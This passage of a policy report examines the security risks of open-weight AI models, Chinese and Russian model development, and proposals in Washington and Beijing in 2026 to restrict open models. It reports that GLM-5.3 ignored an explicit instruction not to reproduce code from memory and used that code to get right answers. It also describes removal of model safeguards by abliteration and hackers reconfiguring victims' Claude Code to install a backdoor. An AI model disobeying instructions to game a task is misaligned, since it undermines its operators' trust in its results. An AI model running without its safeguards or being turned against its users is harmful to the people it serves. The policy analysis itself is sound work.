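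Anthropic's researchers report that these attacks failed against the company's own safeguarded models. This is partly because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot run abliteration on it. According to Tom's Hardware, the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, so Zhipu had evidently tried to train it to refuse. But Irregular reported that the official release refused none of its 13 attack scenarios. Perhaps the model recognised a plain request for malware more readily than a long simulated operation.

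Zhipu's two-week delay was its last chance to correct mistakes in the original release of GLM-5.3. It can still publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the first one.

The strongest reason to doubt this concern is that removing a model's safeguards matters less if the model offers attackers little beyond existing tools. For GLM-5.3, though, the tests suggest that the refusals were blocking considerable ability. Removing refusals also has legitimate uses. Security teams run altered models to simulate attacks, and network defenders sometimes need a model that will write an exploit. In June the security company Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 and recommended it for defensive work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

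### Loss of usage records

Investigators can ask a hosted service for records of what its customers requested, but when someone runs a downloaded model, there is no such service to ask. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that logging and monitoring become the job of whoever runs the model. Some operators, such as hospitals, may do this well, but criminals have no reason to keep records that police could use.

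The joint advisory is good evidence that such records are useful. The three agencies could list which American models each Chinese company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. Mistakes in those lists suggest that the agencies used the records carelessly, but with an open model they would have had no records to use. Similarly, Anthropic could describe the extortion case of August 2025 in detail because the attacker had worked through its service.

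Both examples also show the limits of usage records. The extortionist had reached at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic disclosed the case. The Chinese companies hid their identities by using resellers and services that strip out customers' details, and their campaigns went on for almost two years, according to the advisory. A competent intelligence service could do the same, or use its own model. Usage records are therefore most useful against criminals and careless state hackers. A ban on open models would preserve those records only if these people couldn't get a good open model from elsewhere.

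### Hidden behaviour and dependence

The last concern is the risk that Chinese models pose to American users. A model might have hidden behaviour, such as writing flawed code for certain customers. Its developer might also gain influence over companies that cannot easily replace the model. CNAS makes both arguments, and the House committees base most of their report on them.

The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models will be harder to trace than the equipment because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products.

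There is good evidence that American companies use these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees also cite OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

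That figure is a poor guide to the economy as a whole. The committees warn that it could greatly understate use, because it misses companies that run the models on their own machines. It could also overstate the Chinese share, since many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly rather than through OpenRouter.

The evidence of hidden behaviour is much weaker. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls the House report "a bit handwavy" on specific risks and notes that hard-to-detect problems could exist in any AI system, wherever it comes from. Tests can miss a hidden flaw, but that possibility is not evidence that one exists.

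Testers have found ordinary faults, which are easier to act on. When Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach the right answer. A company that lets such a model operate its systems should worry about this behavior, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended it.

Experts disagree about how carefully companies handle these risks. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything these models produce as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the files and accepts only secure file formats. DoorDash was describing its own precautions to investigators, and three firms are too few to show how companies in general behave.

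Uren considers economic dependence the bigger risk because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. However, open weights cannot be recalled once downloaded, which makes them dangerous but also protects their users. Beijing could only deny an American company later versions, and the harm would grow gradually as the company's existing model fell behind.

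### Which concerns apply to American releases

The concerns about hidden behaviour and dependence apply only to Chinese models. They are reasons to inspect those models, keep them out of sensitive systems or build American alternatives. A ban on American open models would make this problem worse, because companies that want weights they can run and adapt would have fewer sources outside China.

The other four concerns could all support restricting an American release, but only when the model offers something that people cannot already download.

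| Concern | Could it support restricting an American release? | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Military gains for a rival | Yes, if the rival has no substitute | The PLA's plans and requests, which mostly name Chinese models |
| Attacks by third parties | Yes, if the model is better at hacking than existing open ones | Tests of GLM-5.3 |
| Removable safeguards | Yes, on the same condition | Anthropic's and CAISI's tests of Chinese models |
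| Lost usage records | Yes, if users would otherwise stay with hosted models | Cases that American companies found in their own logs |
| Hidden behaviour and dependence | No | Use of Chinese models by American companies |

Claude Mythos Preview met that condition in April 2026. If Anthropic had published its weights, every state and criminal group could have had a model that built exploits on its own, months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The count comes from Anthropic and covers flaws found, not flaws fixed. Even so, this is the clearest case in the public record of withholding a model giving defenders useful time. UK AISI urges defenders to use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

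The argument is much weaker for a less capable model. Blocking the release of an American model that was worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 wouldn't stop attackers from using GLM-5.3. It could still deny them an advantage if the American model were easier to run or better at one particular step of an attack, and officials could test for that before release.

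## What open models give Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea would find it much harder than China to train a model near the frontier, but at the end of 2026 they can download Chinese open models. If the United States were the only source of good open models, withholding American weights would probably delay these three countries longer than China. Russia also trains large models of its own, which its officials and executives say are six months to a year behind the best American ones. Much less is public about Iran and North Korea, and most of it concerns hackers who use American hosted services.

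### Russia's own models

Two Russian companies train large language models from scratch, Sber, the country's largest bank, and Yandex, its largest internet company. Sber borrowed ideas from DeepSeek-V3's published design for GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, but trained its own weights. The download page for its 432-billion-parameter successor, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists fifteen tests on which the model averages 60.1 and DeepSeek's V3.2 averages 61.0. GigaChat is much further behind on a test of command-line tasks, where it scores 13.5 and V3.2 scores 29.2. DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was available by mid-August 2026, so Sber took up to eight months to come close to V3.2's average.

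*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by Yandex, confirms that the company's Alice model of October 2025 began as Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex then trained it on several trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. In July 2026 Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, claimed that Yandex only fine-tuned Qwen models, which Yandex denied, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026).

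In September 2026 Yandex published the weights of a smaller model that it had trained from scratch. The model has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, so the main run took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. In Yandex's tests, it scored 86.5% on factual questions in Russian, against 83.2% for a larger DeepSeek model, and 79.0% on English trivia, against 89.4%. The model is small, as a spokesman for Sber, a competitor, pointed out to Vedomosti. He said that there were already many models of this size and that much larger ones decide a country's place in the AI race.

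Estimates of Russia's lag come from people with a stake in the answer. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, put the lag behind the leading models at six to eight months. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said Russia trailed China by about half a year and China trailed the United States by about the same, which would put Russia about a year behind the United States. Neither man cited a published test, but Gref's estimate fits Sber's own scores better.

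Sber has since released GigaChat 4 and claims that it ties with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, which reads like a company announcement. Sber chose which models to compare it with and left out Kimi K3. Local tests can also make Russian models look better than they are. The business site Инк reports that Russian models took the top six places on a test of 14,000 questions about Russia, which did not cover programming or mathematics.

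### Chips, money and staff

Gref blames the gap between Russian and Chinese models on computing power, saying that Chinese companies have practically no limits on theirs, according to Коммерсантъ's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. Chinese companies do face limits, as Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions showed, but Russia's shortage is clearly worse. By 2024, sanctions had made suitable servers harder to buy, and owners could not get official support. A breakdown could mean replacing the whole machine, so careful owners also had to buy spares.

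Russia cannot close the hardware gap with domestic production. The Chinese commentary *消失的大国* (虎嗅网, 2026) says Russia makes chips at 90 to 180 nanometres, a level that leading manufacturers reached around 2000. According to НСН's *За полгода не догоним?*, Alexander Timoshenko, who teaches at a Moscow technical university, thinks Russia would need at least two or three years to catch up with China if it built its own hardware, but perhaps only six months if it could buy it.

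Russian developers can still use some advanced chips. T-Tech, a Moscow company, ran a public demonstration of its model on Nvidia H100s, which American rules bar from sale to Russia. It may have rented them abroad. According to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*, Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, said that Russian developers work around blocks to use foreign computing power. They are also short of money. Another Yandex manager estimated that Western models receive 20 to 30 times as much investment as Yandex's Alice. Russia still trains excellent mathematicians, but many of the best leave for American and British laboratories, according to 虎嗅网.

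Iran and North Korea could each afford a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough for a dozen such clusters. Both countries would have more trouble buying and repairing the chips and finding people who have trained a large model. Little is publicly known about how many chips or experienced engineers either country has, so any claim about how far behind they are is mostly guesswork.

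Iranian developers have adapted American open-weight models. In 2024 the Iranian company Part published Dorna, a Persian-language model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and researchers at the University of Tehran had already built PersianMind on Llama 2. These are small civilian models, but they show how a published model can help a country that has not trained a comparable one. Alibaba was publishing models of the same size by then, so if Llama had been banned, Part could have used one of those instead without much delay.

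### Foreign weights in Russian products

T-Tech's model shows how cheap it is to adapt another company's. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Tech took Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in its vocabulary with pieces of Cyrillic words, and trained it on 40 billion more tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that stage took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or some 6,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $12,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Two larger Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, supplied nearly all the example answers, so T-Tech also distilled those models.

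T-pro 2.0 scored 54% on problems from Russian school mathematics olympiads, while Sber's GigaChat 2 Max scored 14% and YandexGPT 5 Pro 13%. The comparison is a little unfair to the Sber and Yandex models, which have since been replaced and apparently did not write out long reasoning before answering. Alibaba's unmodified Qwen3-32B, on which T-pro is built, scored 53%, so almost all of T-pro's mathematical ability came from Alibaba. T-Tech mainly improved the model's conversation in Russian.

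Many Russian companies rent a foreign model from a Russian cloud provider instead of adapting one themselves. Sostav's *Российский бизнес кратно увеличил использование зарубежных больших языковых моделей* (2026) reports that customers of Yandex's cloud service used 597 billion tokens in the first half of 2026. Yandex's own models accounted for 54% of those tokens, Qwen for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss for 7.5%. Another provider, MWS Cloud, told the newspaper Kommersant that its customers had used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the same period, eleven times as many as in all of 2025. The three largest figures in The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) add up to 434 billion, so at least one of MWS's numbers is wrong.

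The gpt-oss share, about 45 billion tokens in six months on this one service, is direct evidence that an American open-weight release helps Russian companies. Chinese models supplied more than four times as many tokens. If OpenAI had never published gpt-oss, most of its Russian users could probably have used Qwen instead without delay.

The Russian government is uneasy about this dependence. A law of July 2026 distinguishes "sovereign" models, which Russians must develop entirely themselves, from "national" ones, which may include foreign open components. Интерфакс's *Шадаев ожидает регистрации весной минимум двух суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026) reports that Shadaev compared a national model to a three-month-old Chinese child adopted and raised by Russians. He wants to make the two types compulsory in education, health care, government and critical infrastructure, with some exceptions. Organisations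 that use a sovereign model could run a foreign open one alongside it. He also admitted that competing with good free models is very hard.

None of these figures covers the Russian armed forces. *Как России построить "суверенный интеллект". И будет ли он суверенным?* (2026), published by the state-owned outlet Украина.ру, describes defence-industry networks that have no physical link to the outside and where companies cannot use Llama or Mistral's models without a very deep audit. If this partisan source is right, those companies can only use models that they have downloaded or that Russians have built, and no American provider would see what they do with them.

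### What the threat reports can see

American companies regularly catch state hackers on their hosted services. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that they had closed accounts linked to groups from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that two years later Google described Iran's APT42 and North Korea's UNC2970 using its Gemini models. In September 2026 Google found APT42 on Gemini again and blocked the accounts. According to ynet's *גוגל*, the group, which is probably linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had moved on from researching targets and writing deceptive emails to building tools for attacks. Google had already acted against the group in February, so blocking evidently hinders APT42 somewhat but does not keep it away.

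Google's November report also mentions Iranian and North Korean groups, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. In one case, a suspected North Korean group approached cryptocurrency companies through fake recruiters with AI-generated faces. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* adds that, once inside, the attackers changed the settings of the victims' own copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that it could install a backdoor. Withholding a frontier model would not have hindered this operation, because an older image generator could have made the faces and the attackers did not need a good model of their own for the backdoor.

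In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software called LameHug in emails to government bodies and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. LameHug used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write Windows commands that would collect files from the infected computer. The model has open weights, but LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service, according to MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks. Hugging Face could therefore have seen the requests and refused them. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 64 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so APT28 could have run its own copy fairly easily instead.

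Google has described a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, that breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and runs open models there. This gives the group free computing power and prevents AI providers such as Google from seeing its requests. Any hacking group short of chips could do the same, including Iranian and North Korean ones.

| User | Model | Where it ran | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
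| APT42 (Iran) | Gemini | Google's servers | Google |
| APT28 (Russia) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's service | Hugging Face |
| Russian companies | Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss | Russian clouds | The Russian cloud provider |
| UNC6508 (China) | Open models | Victims' cloud accounts | The victim, if it noticed |

These reports are a biased sample, because Google sees what happens on Gemini and only occasionally finds traces of privately run models. Google Threat Intelligence Group has acknowledged that nothing directly prevents attackers from developing their own AI tools. The many cases on hosted services show that some state hackers accept the risk of being watched, presumably because hosted models are better or need no hardware, but given this bias they don't show that Iran and North Korea prefer hosted models to downloaded ones. Google also considers the cost of good models and computing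 power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

### Does a restriction work best against weaker states?

The argument for restricting open models is stronger for these countries than for China. If the United States withholds a model, China can train a substitute within months. Iran probably cannot, and North Korea almost certainly cannot, so both would wait much longer if they relied on their own developers.

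But neither has to depend on them, because either could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot released it. A ban on Amazon's Ergo would therefore have delayed Iran no more than it would have delayed China. American restrictions still matter for the strongest closed models. Limiting access to Mythos Preview kept its hacking capabilities from Iran as well as China until Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

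Access to chips limits what these states can do with a downloaded model. Russia's large companies could probably get enough chips to run Kimi K3, but a small hacking unit might not. Smaller models run on a single chip and are often good enough for writing deceptive emails or simple malicious programs.

### If China stopped publishing

Russian companies began to consider losing access to Chinese models in July 2026, when Reuters reported that Beijing was discussing limits on foreign use of its best ones. One consultant quoted in Газета.Ru's *Российский бизнес призвали готовиться к работе без нейросетей Китая* warned of a double risk, because sanctions already make American models hard to get and Alibaba has stopped publishing its flagship Qwen versions. Another, Alexander Gromov of Data Light, expected little to change for six to twelve months because models already downloaded would keep working.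 Стаценко, in *Китай может ограничить иностранцам доступ к передовым ИИ-моделям*, found large Russian technology firms similarly calm. Several of them sell services, some based on these models, so they have a reason to reassure customers.

Gromov is probably right about the first year. After that, companies like T-Tech would have no new base model to adapt or teacher model to distil. Sber and Yandex could keep developing their own models, though more slowly than before if they also learn from Chinese releases. Russia's models would then matter to Iran and North Korea, which can download GigaChat 4 because Sber published it under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. They would be about as far behind as Russia is.

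American releases would also become more important if there were no new Chinese weights to download. The next version of Ergo could then easily be the best model available to Russia or Iran, and withholding it would set them back somewhat. An American restriction would therefore slow Russia, Iran and North Korea most if China imposed one at the same time.

China might still share models privately, though it is hard to say how likely that is. It has political reasons to help Russia, and giving weights to one friendly government is less risky than publishing them. But Beijing could not take the weights back, and Russian officials who worry about depending on Chinese models might not trust them for sensitive work. Selling hosted access would suit Beijing better because the weights would stay in China. Russian businesses might accept that, but the Russian military probably would not. If Beijing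 secretly gave Russia the weights, American officials might not find out for a long time and could overestimate a restriction's effect.

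## Proposals to restrict open models in Washington and Beijing in 2026

By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had stopped its companies from publishing weights. Most of the American proposals would limit the use of Chinese models, which would do little to slow the companies that make them. No prominent figure in Washington was asking to ban American open-weight releases. China had gone further on paper. In October its Commerce Ministry drafted export controls that would require licences for the largest Chinese models, although open releases would get them automatically.

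### The July letters

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July renewed the American debate over restricting open models. Press reports soon suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 start-ups, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to oppose an outright ban. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, the group argued that a ban could weaken American start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly.

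Two days later, 25 larger companies published a joint letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The companies asked the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions that could drive innovation overseas (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*).

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibition, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that a country relying on a few closed models has single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against its unlawful use.

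In their letter, the start-ups wanted to keep using foreign models, while the larger companies mostly argued for American ones in theirs. A policymaker could consistently ban Kimi from American offices and still let Meta publish any model.

Most of the signatories would gain financially from what they asked for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign. Open models spread demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Meta publishes its own open models. Microsoft and Dell sell the computing power needed to run downloaded models. The investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would otherwise have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

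OpenAI's position is less clear. On the morning of publication, Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list of signatories. By the end of the day the list had grown to 32 names, including OpenAI. Yet according to Scientific American, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that same month that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Ball may have been speaking for himself. Signing also did little to constrain OpenAI, because the letter defends the freedom to publish and OpenAI can go on releasing small models while it sells access to its best ones.

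### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement at the end of July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression at home. He argued that open weights make no difference to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the PLA and China's security ministry. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights can increase that risk, but a ban on business use would not help, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the ones planning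 such attacks.

He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should refuse to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and should act against smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation of American models.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

Amodei also disagreed with the signatories of the joint letter, who assumed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while a defence takes years to organise. He wanted tests to settle the question.

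The first two measures would do more to slow China than any restriction on weights then under discussion. A chip shortage probably explains much of China's lag, and distillation seems to shorten that lag by some months. Mandatory testing would not slow Chinese developers unless Beijing took part. Amodei more or less conceded this when he wrote that testing would have to be global.

All three would also suit Anthropic, which earns its money from hosted access to closed models. Less distillation and fewer chips would weaken its cheapest competitors, and a company that gives its models away has less revenue to pay for tests. That commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, though the evidence on chips mostly supports him. His denial doesn't prove what Anthropic's representatives say in private meetings, but others can compare their lobbying with his public position.

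Amodei argued that openness hardly matters to the military danger. That is true of Chinese models, which the PLA could get even if their weights were not published, but not of an American model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2. He had little need to discuss the American case because no company was proposing to publish the weights of such a model.

### The measures in Washington

The American measures discussed in 2026 differ in whose behaviour they would change. The last column of the table gives the likely effect on Chinese developers.

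| Kind of measure | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it slow Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on American releases | Government tests before release | Voluntary, with open models exempt | No |
| Limit on using Chinese models | Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | In force | Hardly |
| Limit on using Chinese models | Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by two House committees | Hardly |
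| Limit on using Chinese models | Public disclosure by American companies | Under discussion | Slightly, through lost sales |
| Penalty on Chinese developers | Sanctions for distillation | Threatened | Possibly, if they cut off chips or hosting |
| Support for American open models | Public computing power and shared tools | Recommended by the same committees | No, and it might help them |

### Limits on American releases

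In June President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary programme for the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House told the main AI companies how the tests would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, says the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the administration left out Chinese open models too.

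The exemption was a victory for Nvidia and a setback for Amodei. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The government can examine closed models, but the exemption lets developers release open models without a test, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after a mistake. American officials might still ask to test an open model that made a sudden jump in ability, according to press reports relayed by Xinhua.

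It is hard to tell how firm these proposals are, because the White House had not published the framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers. On 3 December the administration met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia again. The commitments reported in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) concern internal controls and outside auditors, and none limits the publication of weights.

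Testing open models would be a sensible precaution against criminals, but it could delay China only if officials held back a model better than anything Chinese companies had. The only federal order that cut off access to American models in 2026 was the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which concerned closed models.

### Limits on using Chinese models

The federal government first targeted DeepSeek. An order from the Department of Homeland Security, made public in October, removed the company's technology from federal civilian systems but did not cover other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba. Reuters had reported a month earlier that a government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

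Two House committees made twelve recommendations in November. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, these include a ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work. The recommendations would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop local bodies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a milder measure for private companies, which would require those using a Chinese model, such as Airbnb, to say so on their websites. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, but could not say whether the idea was gaining support.

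Some companies may stop using Chinese models before a rule requires it. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi.

Security is a reasonable ground for keeping an untested foreign model out of a power grid, but these measures could slow Chinese development only by reducing developers' revenue, and there is little revenue to lose. A company that runs Kimi on its own machines usually pays Moonshot nothing. Moonshot also had more customers than it could serve in July, so losing some Americans would mostly have freed chips for other customers. The committees say that China's leading developers run at a heavy loss and survive with help from state funds and subsidised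 computing. Investors might become somewhat less enthusiastic if the American market closed, but the PLA and Chinese laboratories would still have the same models.

Sanctions could have a larger effect. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States might impose them on Chinese companies that stole intellectual property through distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot that month of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied on 27 July that Washington was inventing pretexts to stigmatise Chinese companies. By mid-November American officials had not punished any Chinese company over distillation.

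Zhipu's case suggests that sanctions may have limited effect. The company is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, given its reported shortage of chips, but it did not stop the company from producing GLM-5.3, the open model that worries American officials most.

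### Support for American open models

The committees also proposed a national American open-weight initiative, which would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is the right approach. He would rather the United States build up its own open models than only hinder China's.

The White House supported open-weight models in principle but had done little to back them. An official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for such models. The day before, Nvidia's board had announced that it would reinstate Huang as chief executive. People familiar with the decision said that Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. But in August the White House had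 left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

Better American open models would not slow China. If the initiative produced the world's best open model, Chinese laboratories could train on its answers, which could even speed them up.

"Lawful access" to frontier models makes this problem worse. An American developer could train a model on Claude's answers with permission and then publish it. Chinese companies could then get some of Claude's ability by downloading that model, without using the false accounts that Anthropic now works to block. The government could reduce what they gain by excluding hacking and biology from the shared material, but any model published for American start-ups would also be available to Chinese ones.

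### Would a restriction hand users to China?

The most common argument against restricting American releases is that China would gain influence. Developers tend to build on models they can download and adapt. They then write software around the model, train staff to use it and tune their hardware for it, which makes switching later expensive. If American companies stopped publishing models, these developers would turn to Chinese ones, and China would gain customers, goodwill and a say in technical standards.

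Chinese policy documents suggest that Beijing thinks in a similar way. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares this strategy to Google's free email, which attracted users first and made money from them later.

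Chinese models are winning among programmers who shop around on price but have made much less progress with ordinary people. In the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories' models handled 73% of the tokens on the OpenRouter service, whose customers are mostly such programmers, and American ones handled 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, used broader measures that reflect what ordinary people choose, and found that American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

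Critics of the influence argument can reply that a large share of cheap tokens is worth little. Between January and mid-November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, is unsure whether open models will produce lasting revenue. A high share on OpenRouter is also poor evidence of dependence, because the service is designed to make switching between models easy. The House committees warn that replacing a model can take a company months of work, but that is much less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

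The claim about standards is even weaker, since Moonshot, for instance, adopted OpenAI's request format. Hardware may matter more. If companies around the world run models that work well on Huawei's chips, Huawei will find it easier to sell its chips abroad, though it first has to make enough for Chinese customers.

Foreign governments have a better reason to prefer downloadable models: nobody can switch them off. In June, a single letter from the US Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline for all users for almost three weeks. A ministry in India or Brazil that remembers this will want weights on its own machines, and will take Chinese ones if it can't get American ones.

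This is a good argument against banning models like Ergo, because a ban would lose the United States some users without slowing China. It gives little reason to publish the strongest models, since American companies already sell access to those almost everywhere, and customers who want that level of ability have no Chinese equivalent to switch to. Amodei's priorities also seem right here, because a few more percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic would not make up for giving a rival's army the best American model.

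### Mixed signals from Beijing

Chinese officials have been debating similar restrictions. Around 8 July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article by a CNAS researcher in The Wire China.

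On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Many people took this as a promise that the releases would continue, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security. The first of the four views on AI that Xi set out in the speech concerned openness, and the second called for security and "controllability". Webster also noted that the phrase about open source dates from a Chinese plan of 2017, before large language models existed.

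Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech, so the ministry meeting had not led to a ban. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

Some companies were already closing their models for commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that several Chinese laboratories had begun to withhold their latest weights because they could not afford to give away models that were expensive to train. Others changed their licences. Moonshot requires large hosts of K3.1 Pro to negotiate a separate agreement, which can bring in money from companies whose assets a court can reach and does not change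 anyone else's access.

### The October draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, put 23 of them under artificial intelligence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains how the draft treats large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of these conditions:

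- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or volume of use.

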